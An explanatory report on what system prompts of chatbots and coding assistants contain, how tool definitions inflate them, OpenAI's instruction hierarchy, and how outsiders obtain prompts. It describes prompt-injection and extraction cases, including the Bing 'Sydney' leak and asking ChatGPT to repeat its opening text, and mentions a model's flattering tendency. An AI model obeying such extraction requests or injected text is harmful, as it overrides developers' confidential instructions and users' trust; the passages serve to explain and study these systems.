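# System prompts of chatbots and coding assistants: what they contain and how much is tool definitions

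## What a system prompt is and how outsiders get to read one

A system prompt is the text that a company places before a user's first message to tell a language model who it is, how to behave and which tools it can use. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have one, as do coding assistants, which let a model read, edit and run code, and customer-service chat windows on shopping sites. System prompts range from two sentences to many pages, and users normally don't see them.

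The system prompt is only part of what an application sends each time it calls a model. The request also contains the conversation so far and a list of available tools. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) recorded such requests from five coding assistants. In their capture of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the sentence the user typed made up 0.03% of the request. Claude Code had added most of the rest: instructions, tool descriptions, and facts such as the date and the folder it was running in.

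### What goes into a request

The provider, the company that runs the model, first splits the request into tokens, the units that a model processes and customers pay for. A token may be a word or part of one. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and everything in the request counts toward that limit. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a simulated Claude Code session with a 200,000-token window. Before the user types anything, the session has loaded 7,850 tokens, including a system prompt of 4,200, project conventions of 1,800, notes from earlier sessions of 680 and several smaller items. The user's request to fix a login bug then adds 45. These figures are illustrative and probably low, because Anthropic's list omits the definitions of Claude Code's built-in tools, which take up most of a real first request.

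The application sends the conversation to the model as an ordered list of messages, each with a role that labels its supposed source. The roles "system" and "developer" label the application's instructions, "user" labels what the person typed, and "assistant" labels the model's earlier replies. Three of the four request formats that Paixão and colleagues found also have a separate field for the main instructions, outside the list of messages. "System prompt" usually refers to this field. The fourth, an OpenAI format, has no such field, so the application sends the main instructions as messages.

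The application assigns each message its role, so the role is weak evidence of who wrote the text. Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, two of the coding assistants in the study, put some of their own text into user messages. Both also sometimes insert an assistant message reading "Got it. Thanks for the context!", which no model wrote.

A model on its own can only produce tokens. To look up a train time or open a file, it needs a tool, which is a program it can call by name. The application describes each tool to the model in a tool definition, a structured entry with the tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments the tool accepts. The harness is the program around the model that builds the requests, runs the tools and returns their results. A chatbot's harness runs largely on the company's servers, while a coding assistant's often runs on the user's own computer.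 Where the harness runs determines who can observe the requests.

### One question, followed through

Suppose that a Norwegian ferry company puts a chatbot on its website. The system prompt has two sentences: "You are the travel assistant of a ferry company. Answer in at most two sentences." The company also gives the model one tool, with this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a town. Use it only for today or tomorrow.",
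  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "town": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the town, e.g. Stavanger"
      },
      "day": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["today", "tomorrow"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["town", "day"]
  }
}
```

The part under `input_schema` is the argument schema. It specifies that a call must include a town, as text, and a day, which can only be one of two words. A traveller now types, "Do I need a raincoat in Bergen tomorrow?"

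The harness sends the system prompt, the tool definition and the question to the model. The model has no forecast, so it first writes a tool call with the name `get_forecast` and the arguments "Bergen" and "tomorrow". The call is only text in an agreed format. The harness recognises it, passes the two values to a weather service and gets back "rain, 9 °C". It then sends the model everything from the first request again, with the call and the result added to the list of messages. This time the model writes, "Yes, take a raincoat. Bergen will have rain and about 9 °C tomorrow." The reply contains no tool call, so the harness shows it to the traveller and stops.

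The traveller has seen one question and one answer, but the model has processed the system prompt and the tool definition twice. A coding assistant that makes fifty tool calls one after another processes its system prompt and tool definitions fifty-one times, though with prompt caching the provider stores the processed start of the request, so the repeats cost less.

### Whether the tool list belongs to the system prompt

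A request usually lists tool definitions separately from the system prompt. Anthropic's developer documentation has `system`, `tools` and `messages` as three separate fields, and all four formats in the study by Paixão and colleagues put the tools in their own list.

A model, however, reads its input as one run of tokens rather than as separate fields. The provider therefore has to turn the list of tools into text and place it ahead of the conversation, where it becomes part of the system text. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a system or developer message lists the available tools, each with some documentation and the syntax for calling it.

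Anthropic's token counter gives a rough idea of how much the conversion adds. A request with the system prompt "You are a scientist" and the greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 14 tokens. A request with a short question about the weather in San Francisco and a single weather tool comes to 403. The question and the tool's definition, which is about 240 characters without its spacing, are far too short to account for the difference. Most of it is probably wording that Anthropic adds to explain how to call tools.

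The following sections count system prompts and tool definitions separately. In these counts, "system prompt" means the instructions that a company or developer places before the user's first message, excluding tool definitions unless the text states otherwise. "Instruction text" means all the prose that the application adds, whether in the system prompt or in messages, and also excludes tool definitions. The distinction matters because tool definitions made up 19% to 77% of the first request in the August 2026 versions of the five coding assistants.

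Developers also write instructions inside tool definitions, so no count separates instructions from tools cleanly. In the ferry example, the tool's description contains a rule of behaviour, "Use it only for today or tomorrow". The term "tool instructions" covers such prose wherever it appears.

### Whose instructions count for more

The model receives the ferry company's two-sentence limit and the traveller's question as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence forces it to give the limit priority. Developers therefore train models to give text under some roles more authority than text under others, so that a traveller who asks for a ten-page essay on Bergen's climate should still get two sentences.

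OpenAI has published the order it intends, which it calls the chain of command, in the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old text with the new and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The levels, in the terms of the October 2025 version, run from the top down:

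| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies, never a message | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI only, through the Spec or through system messages | Root |
| Developer | Developers' messages, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system; developers can switch off the defaults |
| User | Users' messages, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root, system and developer; users and developers can switch off the defaults by explicit instruction |
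| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, such as those on style | Users and developers, even by implication |
| No authority | Earlier assistant messages, tool results, quoted text, images | Does not apply: the model should treat these as information, unless a higher level gives them force |

In OpenAI's example of an implicit override, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

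In this scheme, "system" means OpenAI. If the ferry company builds its chatbot on an OpenAI model, the text that most people would call its system prompt ranks one step lower, as a developer instruction, and OpenAI can place system messages above it. Tool results are in the bottom row, so if the weather service sent back a forecast with a line telling the assistant to recommend a rival ferry, the model should ignore that line. But the tool's definition sits in a system or developer message, so on a plain reading of the rules its wording carries the authority of that message.

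According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision moved at least one rule, the duty to control and communicate an action's side effects, from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. The division of responsibilities remained similar. In the company's account, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

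All of this describes intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report on the revision, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives some of the reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the text, and it cannot cover every situation in use. A model may also give the right responses in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A line in a system prompt therefore makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

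### How outsiders get to read the text

The simplest evidence is a prompt that the company publishes. Nobody has to reconstruct the text, so the wording is almost certainly accurate. But the company decides which products to cover, whether to include tool definitions and passages that it switches on only for some users, and how soon to update the page after a change. A reader cannot tell from the page alone whether the prompt is complete and current.

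Official statements about a prompt are even weaker. Anthropic's simulated session gives the length of Claude Code's system prompt and a one-line summary, with the remark "You never see it", but not the text. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised to be more open when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour, for instance through system messages, and never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. Neither commitment requires it to publish the messages.

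Outsiders can also read a system prompt when the program's code is open source. Paixão and colleagues studied five coding assistants, and all but Claude Code are open source (OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode). Anyone can read the files from which these programs build their requests to the model, along with the files' edit history. The researchers grouped the edits that changed these requests into 496 units, mostly pull requests (proposed code changes with their discussion), and found a direct explanation for the new wording or tools in 48% of them.

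But a repository holds only the parts of a request, and the program assembles them when it runs. A developer can change the model's instructions without editing any prompt file, by changing the single line of code that selects which file to send. Some text can come from another software package, and a setting can determine whether the program sends a passage. Someone who reads only the prompt files can easily miss these details or count text that never reaches a model.

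Capturing traffic avoids that problem by recording what the program actually sends. Paixão and colleagues installed each release of the five assistants in a fresh, isolated environment and redirected its requests to their own server instead of the model provider's. They gave each release the input "I AM THE USER PROMPT" and kept the first request to the main model that contained those words. The method worked for 1,886 of 1,911 releases, including 493 of Claude Code, whose source code is closed. This is the strongest evidence available for coding assistants because it includes both the instructions and the tool definitions and links them to a version number.

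It still has gaps. The researchers kept only the first request, so they did not see instructions that an assistant loads later for particular tasks. They ran each release once, in an empty folder and mostly with default settings. Developers also adapt requests to particular models, so a user who picks a different model may get different text. A product can also have more than one system prompt. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Code hands a piece of research to a second session of the model, which starts with its own, shorter system prompt of 900 tokens.

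People who record traffic on their own machine also can't see what the provider adds to a request after it leaves the harness and before the model reads it. OpenAI states that it may insert system messages into a developer's request, and that the developer may not know about them. Anthropic notes that its token counts may include tokens it adds automatically.

Chatbot prompts are harder to obtain. The company adds the system prompt on its servers, so someone who records a chatbot's traffic in a browser will mostly see their own message going out and the answer coming back. Much of what outsiders know about unpublished chatbot prompts therefore comes from leaks. Models can be induced to repeat their prompts, and Paixão and colleagues cite several studies showing that outsiders can often recover hidden prompts, including those of coding assistants.

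A leaked text may be incomplete, because the model stopped early or left out a section. It may also be out of date. Among the coding assistants, 29% of updates from one release to the next changed the instructions or the tools, so it is hard to tell which release a leak came from if it has no date or version number. The worst problem is that the model may invent part of the text. It recites its prompt one token at a time, as it writes anything else, and can fill a gap with a sentence that sounds right.

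If several people recover the same passage word for word in separate conversations, the model is less likely to have invented it, because invented text usually varies from one conversation to the next. A match with published or captured text from the same period is stronger evidence. Agreement among leaks is still poor evidence that they are complete, because the model may leave out the same passage every time.

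## 2021 to mid-2025: how chatbot prompts grew with tools

In December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers at Anthropic described the first long prompt in this history and put its full text online. The 4,600-word prompt made a plain language model act as an assistant. ChatGPT started with a far shorter prompt, which grew mostly because OpenAI added tools.

### Anthropic's 14 sample conversations

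In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues used models trained only to predict the next token of web pages, books and code. Such a model continues the text it is given, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. The researchers therefore placed 14 invented conversations before the user's message. In each, an assistant gives a person polite, helpful and accurate replies, so the most likely continuation is another reply of that kind.

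Two of the researchers wrote the conversations "in an ad hoc manner", before the team had built any tests. None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompt still improved the models' choices on the team's questions about harmful behaviour, and larger models did better than smaller ones. With the prompt, the small models did worse on two programming tests, probably because it confused them, while the two largest models did better.

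The prompt was expensive to use. The models had a context window of 8,192 tokens and the prompt left only about 1,500 of them free, so it took up roughly four fifths of the window. To get the effect without the text, the team introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would behave with one:

1. The researchers put the prompt in front of many text samples. Half were ordinary training text and half were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.
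2. They ran the samples through their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each position they stored the 50 most probable next tokens and their probabilities.
3. They took the prompt away and trained models of every size to give the same probabilities from the samples alone.

The training minimises this quantity:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

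C is the prompt, X is the text sample, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sure" 40% of the time with the prompt and 2% of the time without it. Training then raises the 2% towards 40% and adjusts the probabilities of other tokens in the same way.

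Training the model directly on the 14 conversations would have a different effect from putting them in the prompt, which the team illustrated with a toy example. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, as if it had just read the list. A model trained on that list has learned that such lists exist, so it does not start at 64, although it soon picks up the counting pattern if someone continues the list.

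Distillation preserved most of the prompt's effect. Contractors who chatted with pairs of models preferred the prompted version to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, and the two methods reduced toxic text by similar amounts. The prompt's length also made little difference to the contractors. With one sample conversation in its prompt, the largest model still won 47% of comparisons against the version with all 14. But the contractors hardly distinguished the 52-billion-parameter model from one a quarter of its size, so they may have missed real differences in these comparisons too.

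Askell and colleagues expected prompts to be limited in how honest they could make a model. A model that imitates a helpful assistant may, for example, imply that it can book a flight, which their assistant could not do because it had no tools.

### ChatGPT's 21 words and Bing's secret rules

In early 2023 OpenAI documented the format in which ChatGPT models received conversations. The 21-word system message in its example contains the model's identity (ChatGPT, "a large language model trained by OpenAI"), an instruction to answer "as concisely as possible", and two dates: the model's knowledge cutoff (1 September 2021) and the current date (1 March 2023). The GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) preserved a copy of the documentation in *openai's chat markup language*, and *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (2023), a blog post from 2 March, quotes the same example, so the wording is reliable. But OpenAI's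 documentation doesn't prove that the live product used exactly this text. In its developer documentation, Microsoft suggests a shorter message for ChatGPT-like behaviour: "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI."

A system message of one or two sentences could be enough because OpenAI had already trained the model to hold a conversation. A longer one might not have achieved much. In the documentation that edwardzjl copied, OpenAI said that it had "trained only on a few system messages" and that examples from the user influenced its models much more. It advised developers to move an instruction into a user message if it didn't work in the system message, and to add sample exchanges, much as Anthropic had done in 2021. OpenAI also promised that the system message would soon make its models "much more steerable".

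Microsoft had already written longer instructions for the chatbot in its Bing search engine. On 8 February 2023, a day after the launch, the Stanford student Kevin Liu used a prompt injection, a message that gets a model to ignore its developer's instructions, to make the chatbot reveal them. They were a list of rules about a chatbot called Sydney, "the chat mode of Microsoft Bing Search". Sydney had to introduce itself with "This is Bing", but only at the start of a conversation. It was not allowed to write jokes or poems for influential politicians or to disclose the name Sydney. If a user asked for the rules, it had to decline because they were "confidential and permanent".

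Another user, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same rules the next day, even though they included rules on secrecy. BGR reported that Microsoft then confirmed the rules were real and that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat feature. The evidence for the Bing list is therefore stronger than for most leaks, although the leaked copies may have been incomplete.

### One block of text for each tool

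Bing's chatbot could search the web from the start. OpenAI tested browsing in ChatGPT in May 2023 and announced it for paying subscribers on 27 September, according to the Reuters Institute's *ChatGPT is now online*. Subscribers could soon also use ChatGPT to run code and generate images. Each of these tools added a block of text to the prompt.

A copy from 7 February 2024 shows the blocks side by side. webchick (2024), in *ChatGPT base prompt*, obtained it by asking ChatGPT to repeat the words above, starting with "You are ChatGPT". The text has about 700 words:

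| Block | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 25 | Name and maker of the model, two dates, and a note that it can take images as input |
| Code execution (`python`) | about 70 | Where the code runs, the 60-second limit, where to save files, no internet access |
| Image generation (`dalle`) | about 450 | Eight numbered rules, then the definition of the tool |
| Voice (`voice_mode`) | 14 | A note that voice functions don't work in text conversations |
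| Browsing (`browser`) | about 135 | When to browse, three steps to follow, how to cite |

The opening is barely longer than the 21 words of March 2023, and nearly everything else concerns tools. Most of the image block is policy. For instance, it forbids imitating artists whose latest work dates from after 1912. The model must instead replace the artist's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium. Several people seem to have written the block, since one rule forbids making more than one image while the tool's definition sets the default at two.

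Another user's copy from 10 January 2024 has nearly the same wording, so ChatGPT almost certainly didn't invent the text. But the browsing block in the January copy is about twice as long. It describes the functions for searching and opening pages, and instructs the model to open three to ten pages and prefer trustworthy sources. The February copy mentions two of these functions without describing them. ChatGPT probably left the descriptions out when it recited the prompt, though OpenAI may have cut them between the two dates.

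A third version spread widely that month. On X, Dylan Patel blamed a 1,700-token prompt for ChatGPT working worse than six months earlier, according to *ChatGPT의 게으름은 무려 1,700 토큰짜리 시스템 프롬프트 때문이라는 주장이 제기됨*, a post on a Korean programming forum. Patel also suggested that anyone could extract the same text, which the blog post *chatgpt prompt speculations* calls misleading. Much of the wording in Patel's version also appears in the other copies, which supports its accuracy but is not evidence that the prompt's length made ChatGPT worse.

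An unnamed model that appeared in April 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, shows how little text OpenAI used without tools. The model later turned out to be OpenAI's. In *57 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the blogger Simon Willison recorded what seemed to be its system prompt. The 27-word prompt had the same opening as ChatGPT's, with newer dates and a line reading "Personality: v2".

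The prompt kept growing as OpenAI added features. In February 2024 ChatGPT gained a memory feature, which Willison found was a tool called `bio` with a 35-word description. The model sends the tool a note, and the harness inserts the saved notes into the prompts of later conversations, so the prompt now differs slightly between users. In January 2025 OpenAI added a tool for scheduling tasks, with about 340 words of instructions. These specify a calendar format, the wording of confirmations and what to tell the user after an error, and include the advice to "lean toward NOT suggesting tasks".

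A prompt can also need to mention a tool that the model lacks. Claude had behaved as though it could open links and videos, so in March 2024 Anthropic added a line to its prompt saying that Claude could not open them and should ask the user to paste in the content.

Willison extracted several of these texts by asking ChatGPT for them, and trusts the results because models are good at repeating earlier text from the same conversation. Willison also noticed that OpenAI put the tool definitions for its own products inside the system prompt, in a style resembling program code, instead of using the structured format it offers developers. Word counts of ChatGPT's prompt therefore normally include its tool definitions.

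### Claude's 16,739 words

In May 2025, Ásgeir Thor Johnson got Claude to output its system prompt. The writer Drew Breunig counted 16,739 words in it. ChatGPT's prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini model had 2,218 words, about 13% as many.

Tool definitions make up the largest part of Claude's prompt. They describe 14 tools, which Breunig attributes to MCP servers, add-ons that give a model tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Other tool instructions, outside the definitions, cover citations, search, Google services and "artifacts", the longer documents and programs that Claude displays in a separate window. The five lines on Google services include an instruction not to guess a person's email address from their first name, since colleagues may have the same first name. A section on Claude's general behaviour comes last.

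Nearly 80% of the prompt concerns tools, including instructions outside the tool definitions. This share is therefore not comparable with those for the five coding assistants, which cover definitions alone. The remaining text, roughly 3,400 words, is still 1.5 times as long as the whole o4-mini prompt.

Breunig suggests that Anthropic split the tool text in two, as programmers divide up code, so that other applications can use the same definitions unchanged. The definitions contain what any application needs to know about a tool, and the other sections contain what matters only in the chatbot.

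The definition of the web search tool is about as simple as the one for the ferry company's forecast. It has the name `web_search`, the description "Search the web" and a schema with a single required argument, the query text. The schema's title, `BraveSearchParams`, suggests that the queries went to the Brave search engine. The Google Drive search tool, by contrast, has a description of more than 1,700 words, which is over a tenth of Claude's prompt and more than twice the length of the ChatGPT prompt that webchick obtained.

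### Why a search tool needs pages of instructions

With only the short definition, Claude could make a valid search but would have no guidance on when to search or how to use the results. Anthropic wrote that guidance in prose.

The model judges when to search, and Anthropic could change that judgement by rewriting a few sentences of the prompt. In the Claude 3.7 prompt that Johnson extracted, Anthropic instructed the model to answer most questions from its own knowledge and, if a search might help, only to offer one. Several passages repeat that it should not search for things it already knows, which Breunig takes as a sign that the habit was hard to suppress. For Claude 4, the next version, Anthropic instead told the model to "search immediately" on time-sensitive topics. Breunig's main explanation is that more people had begun to use Claude as a search engine.

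Once the search results arrive, the model has to cite them in a form the harness can process. OpenAI's February 2024 prompt specified that each reference consist of a message number and link text between unusual brackets. The harness presumably turned each reference into a link, which works only if the model reproduces the pattern exactly. The same prompt required at least three sources for each search.

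Search also adds copyright rules to the prompt, because it fills the context window with other people's articles, which the model could copy out. According to the Reuters Institute, OpenAI took its first browsing test offline after it emerged that people could use it to read paywalled articles. By January 2024 OpenAI had also removed a function for quoting lines from web pages, probably for similar reasons. In January 2025 Willison published notes on the system prompt of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. One sentence of the prompt lists song lyrics with weapons and gambling among the subjects of tasks Operator should refuse. Willison guesses that AI companies want to avoid a fight with the music industry.

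### What left the prompt, and which lengths are comparable

Anthropic also removed some text. Claude 3.7's prompt included short fixes for known weaknesses, such as a method for counting the letters in a word. Claude 4's prompt had none of these fixes, yet the model still counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly. Breunig concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the behaviour into the model. If so, the fixes moved from the prompt into the model, as the 14 conversations of 2021 had, though not necessarily by context distillation. Tool instructions are harder to move this way, because a company can add or change a tool between rounds of training.

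Larger context windows made room for the text that stayed in the prompt. Breunig puts Claude's prompt at about 23,000 tokens, a little over 11% of its 200,000-token window. Anthropic's 2021 prompt had less than a third as many words but took up most of its model's context window.

| Date | Product | Words | Tools | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Anthropic's research assistant | 4,600 | None | Published by the company |
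| February 2023 | Bing chatbot | No reliable count | Web search | Leak, confirmed by Microsoft |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | 21 | None | Example in OpenAI's documentation |
| February 2024 | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | about 700 | Code, images, browsing | Leak, probably incomplete |
| May 2025 | ChatGPT with o4-mini | 2,218 | Number not given | Breunig's count of an unpublished prompt |
| May 2025 | Claude 3.7 | 16,739 | 14 | Leak, counted by Breunig |

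The two counts from May 2025 are the most comparable, because the same person made them at the same time and both include the text about tools. Part of the difference may still come from which features were switched on, such as Claude's access to Google services. The ChatGPT prompts of 2024 and 2025 allow a rougher comparison. The 2025 prompt is about three times as long, or about two and a half times if the 2024 prompt had the longer browsing block of January. The 4,600 words of 2021 are sample conversations with no tools, and the 21 words of 2023 come from a manual, so neither is comparable with the later figures.

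## 2024 to 2026: what chatbot prompts tell the model to do

About a fifth of Claude's May 2025 system prompt did not concern tools. In that part, Anthropic told the model what it was, how to talk to people and what to refuse. Anthropic publishes this text, so changes to it are easier to track than changes to the tool text.

### What Anthropic publishes

The archive starts with a Claude 3 prompt from July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). Each model now has its own page, often with several dated versions that readers can compare line by line. Willison has automated the comparison and uses an OpenAI model to summarise each change, rather than Claude, whose own prompt might affect its summary (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*).

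xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, has an official prompt repository, although Willison calls Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) used the xAI repository as a source.

Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company's archive gives one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with search turned on. The archive also leaves out the tool definitions and the prompts of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work.

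An unofficial copy of two Claude prompts, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, suggests that the unofficial and published versions differ in substance. Claude "searches before EVERY factual question about the present-day world" under one rule in the copy, but under the published prompts for later models it gives the latest information it has and suggests turning on web search.

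### One prompt, counted by subject

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page that gives the prompts in English, includes a version dated 9 November 2026. By then Anthropic offered several newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The Opus 5 prompt is about 4,080 words long, not counting section tags.

| Subject | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
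| Identity, products and company news | 900 | 22% |
| Politics and contested questions | 730 | 18% |
| Refusals, including child safety | 730 | 18% |
| User wellbeing | 700 | 17% |
| Tone, formatting and reactions to criticism | 500 | 12% |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | 250 | 6% |
| Knowledge cutoff and current date | 140 | 3% |
| Reminders that Anthropic may add during a chat | 130 | 3% |

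Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the first version of the model's system prompt, dated 24 July, which had about 3,190 words. More than half of the text Anthropic added in the following months concerns politics, and about a quarter concerns medicines for children. No section covers privacy, copyright or the secrecy of the prompt.

### Identity, date and knowledge

Most chatbot prompts begin with the name of the model's maker and the date. A copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt posted by a user (alespignaNT, 2026, *System Prompt*) starts with "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic" and gives the date as 6 February 2026. ChatGPT's leaked prompts from 2024 open in much the same way.

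In May 2025 Willison tested whether Claude Opus 4 could identify itself without the chat prompt (Willison, 2025, *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*). He asked it "what model are you?" through Anthropic's developer interface, where that prompt does not apply. It answered that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but did not give its version. The model had evidently learned its name and maker in training, and in the chat product the prompt supplied the version.

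Most of the identity section in the Opus 5 prompt describes products. The section also contains news from after the model's training. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to confirm these events if a user asks. Another passage explains that someone who selected Fable may get a reply from Opus 5 because Anthropic's safeguards redirect queries on some sensitive topics, which happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

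The harness inserts the current date at a placeholder. In the Claude 4 prompt the placeholder was in the second line, but by September 2026 Anthropic had moved it almost to the end. Willison notes that this makes sense for caching. A provider can reuse the stored start of a request only up to the first change, so a new date in the second line would force it to reprocess nearly the whole prompt.

The prompt also states the model's knowledge cutoff. Opus 5's is the end of May 2026, and Anthropic tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual" from that month would if talking to someone from the current date. The stated cutoff is not always when the training data ends. Claude 4's prompt gave January 2025, while Anthropic's documentation gave March. Willison suspects that the earlier date keeps the model from answering confidently about months for which its information is incomplete.

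Claude 4's prompt also stated that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 presidential election. Models had learned to reject Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, and without this line Claude would deny that he was president. Willison reports that Anthropic dropped the line from the prompt for Opus 4.7, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

### Tone, length and flattery

Anthropic tells Opus 5 to use a warm tone, to keep answers "focused, brief, and concise" and to ask no more than one question per reply. The model may swear only if the user asks it to or swears a lot, and then sparingly. In a newer passage, Anthropic tells it to write plainly, "the way a knowledgeable person would talk", and to avoid habits such as asides between dashes, sentences of the form "not X, but Y" and the phrase "honest caveat".

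Claude 4's prompt ended with a rule against flattery. Claude was never to start a reply by calling a question or idea "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent" or anything similar. Willison connects this rule with language models' tendency to please users, which ChatGPT had shown a few weeks earlier. The November 2026 prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 no longer include the rule.

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its rules on lists. In May 2025 it discouraged them in several passages, one of which told Claude not to use lists "in chit chat". The November 2026 version of the Opus 4.7 prompt, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), still requires prose for reports and explanations unless the user asks for a list. The Opus 5 prompt has a single, looser rule that permits lists when the user wants them or when they make complicated content clearer.

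Other companies have written less about tone. The only instruction in OpenAI's 21-word example from 2023 is to answer concisely. The published prompt for Grok's replies on X gave the model "a fantastic sense of dry humor" until xAI deleted the line on 15 July 2025 (Neumann et al.).

### Limits on advice and knowledge

Some instructions cover the limits of what the model can do or know. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 tells it to respond to questions about prices or message limits by saying it doesn't know and referring the user to the support site. For legal and financial questions, the prompt tells Claude to give facts instead of confident recommendations and to mention that it "isn't a lawyer or financial advisor". It also tells Claude to check whether a file is there, since users sometimes forget to attach one.

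The rules on children's medicine are far more detailed. They apply only if the user says that the medicine is for a child and is not a healthcare professional asking for work. Claude must then:

1. ask for the child's age and weight, if the user has given neither;
2. follow the prescription label, if a doctor prescribed the medicine;
3. otherwise look up the product's label, if web search is available, and check it against an official copy;
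4. give no dose from memory if it can't find the label, and refer the user to the dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

The procedure depends on web search, but the published prompt is for chats without web search. Anthropic probably reuses the passage in several versions of the prompt.

In September 2026 Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a general rule against guessing. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude should say when it cannot verify a web address, name or figure it gives. If it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know.

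### Privacy

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users and found that privacy and freedom from bias stood out among the values participants wanted in system prompts. The published Claude prompts contain little about privacy. The clearest rule, in the Fable 5.1 prompt, is that Claude may not use a name the user has not given, even if it could infer one from an email address or username. Anthropic reasons that using such a name makes a claim about who someone is, which Claude cannot verify.

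Most of the known privacy rules are in the unpublished text about Claude's memory feature. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked prompts for Fable 5 and 5.1. Both list financial details as sensitive, including income, debts and credit scores, but the 5.1 prompt adds many cases. It treats the amount someone has saved so far as sensitive but not their savings goal, and it allows Claude to store a user's rent or the name of their bank. Breunig infers that people often ask Claude for help with money and that the earlier, shorter definition caused enough problems for Anthropic to rewrite it.

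The leaked list is consistent with Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which describe a setting for sensitive topics introduced in late August 2026. Memory leaves out subjects such as health and beliefs unless the user turns the setting on.

Other instructions encourage Claude to look up personal information. The Opus 4.7 prompt describes a tool search that Claude can use to find the user's location and details of past conversations. Anthropic tells Claude to call it before asking the user for this information, and says "No permission is needed". For example, if someone asks whether "my team" won last night, Claude should first find out which team they follow and then look up the score.

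### Refusals and user wellbeing

In the Opus 5 prompt, the refusal rules come after a short statement, "Claude defaults to helping". The prompt tells Claude to decline only if helping would create a concrete and specific risk of serious harm, not because a request is merely edgy or uncomfortable.

Child safety accounts for about half of the refusal section, which also covers weapons and malicious code. Many of the rules are meant to stop users from getting around a refusal. Claude must not accept that information is already public, or that a request is part of a story, as a reason to help with weapons. It has to judge the conversation as a whole, so that a user cannot obtain an attack plan one harmless-looking step at a time. If a summary of an earlier chat shows that Claude already helped, Claude must not treat that as permission to continue ("past assistance is not authorization").

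Anthropic rewrote the rules on drugs for Fable 5.1. Claude should still refuse to explain how to make illegal substances and should not give doses, but it should give life-saving information such as the signs of an overdose. It can also refer users to three harm-reduction sites. Willison searched the archive with a script and found that no earlier Claude prompt linked to websites other than Anthropic's.

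Refusal rules can also change within months. Neumann and colleagues report that Anthropic first permitted creative writing with sexual or violent themes, within limits, and then prohibited "graphic sexual or violent creative writing content". The Opus 5 prompt of November 2026 has neither rule and mentions sexual content only in connection with minors.

The wellbeing section covers users in distress. In a crisis, Claude should put the person's wellbeing ahead of the task, because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". It must not diagnose anyone or reinforce delusions, and if someone shows signs of an eating disorder, it should not give precise diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation. The section also corrects an outdated fact by directing Claude to refer people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because another organisation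 has shut down its helpline.

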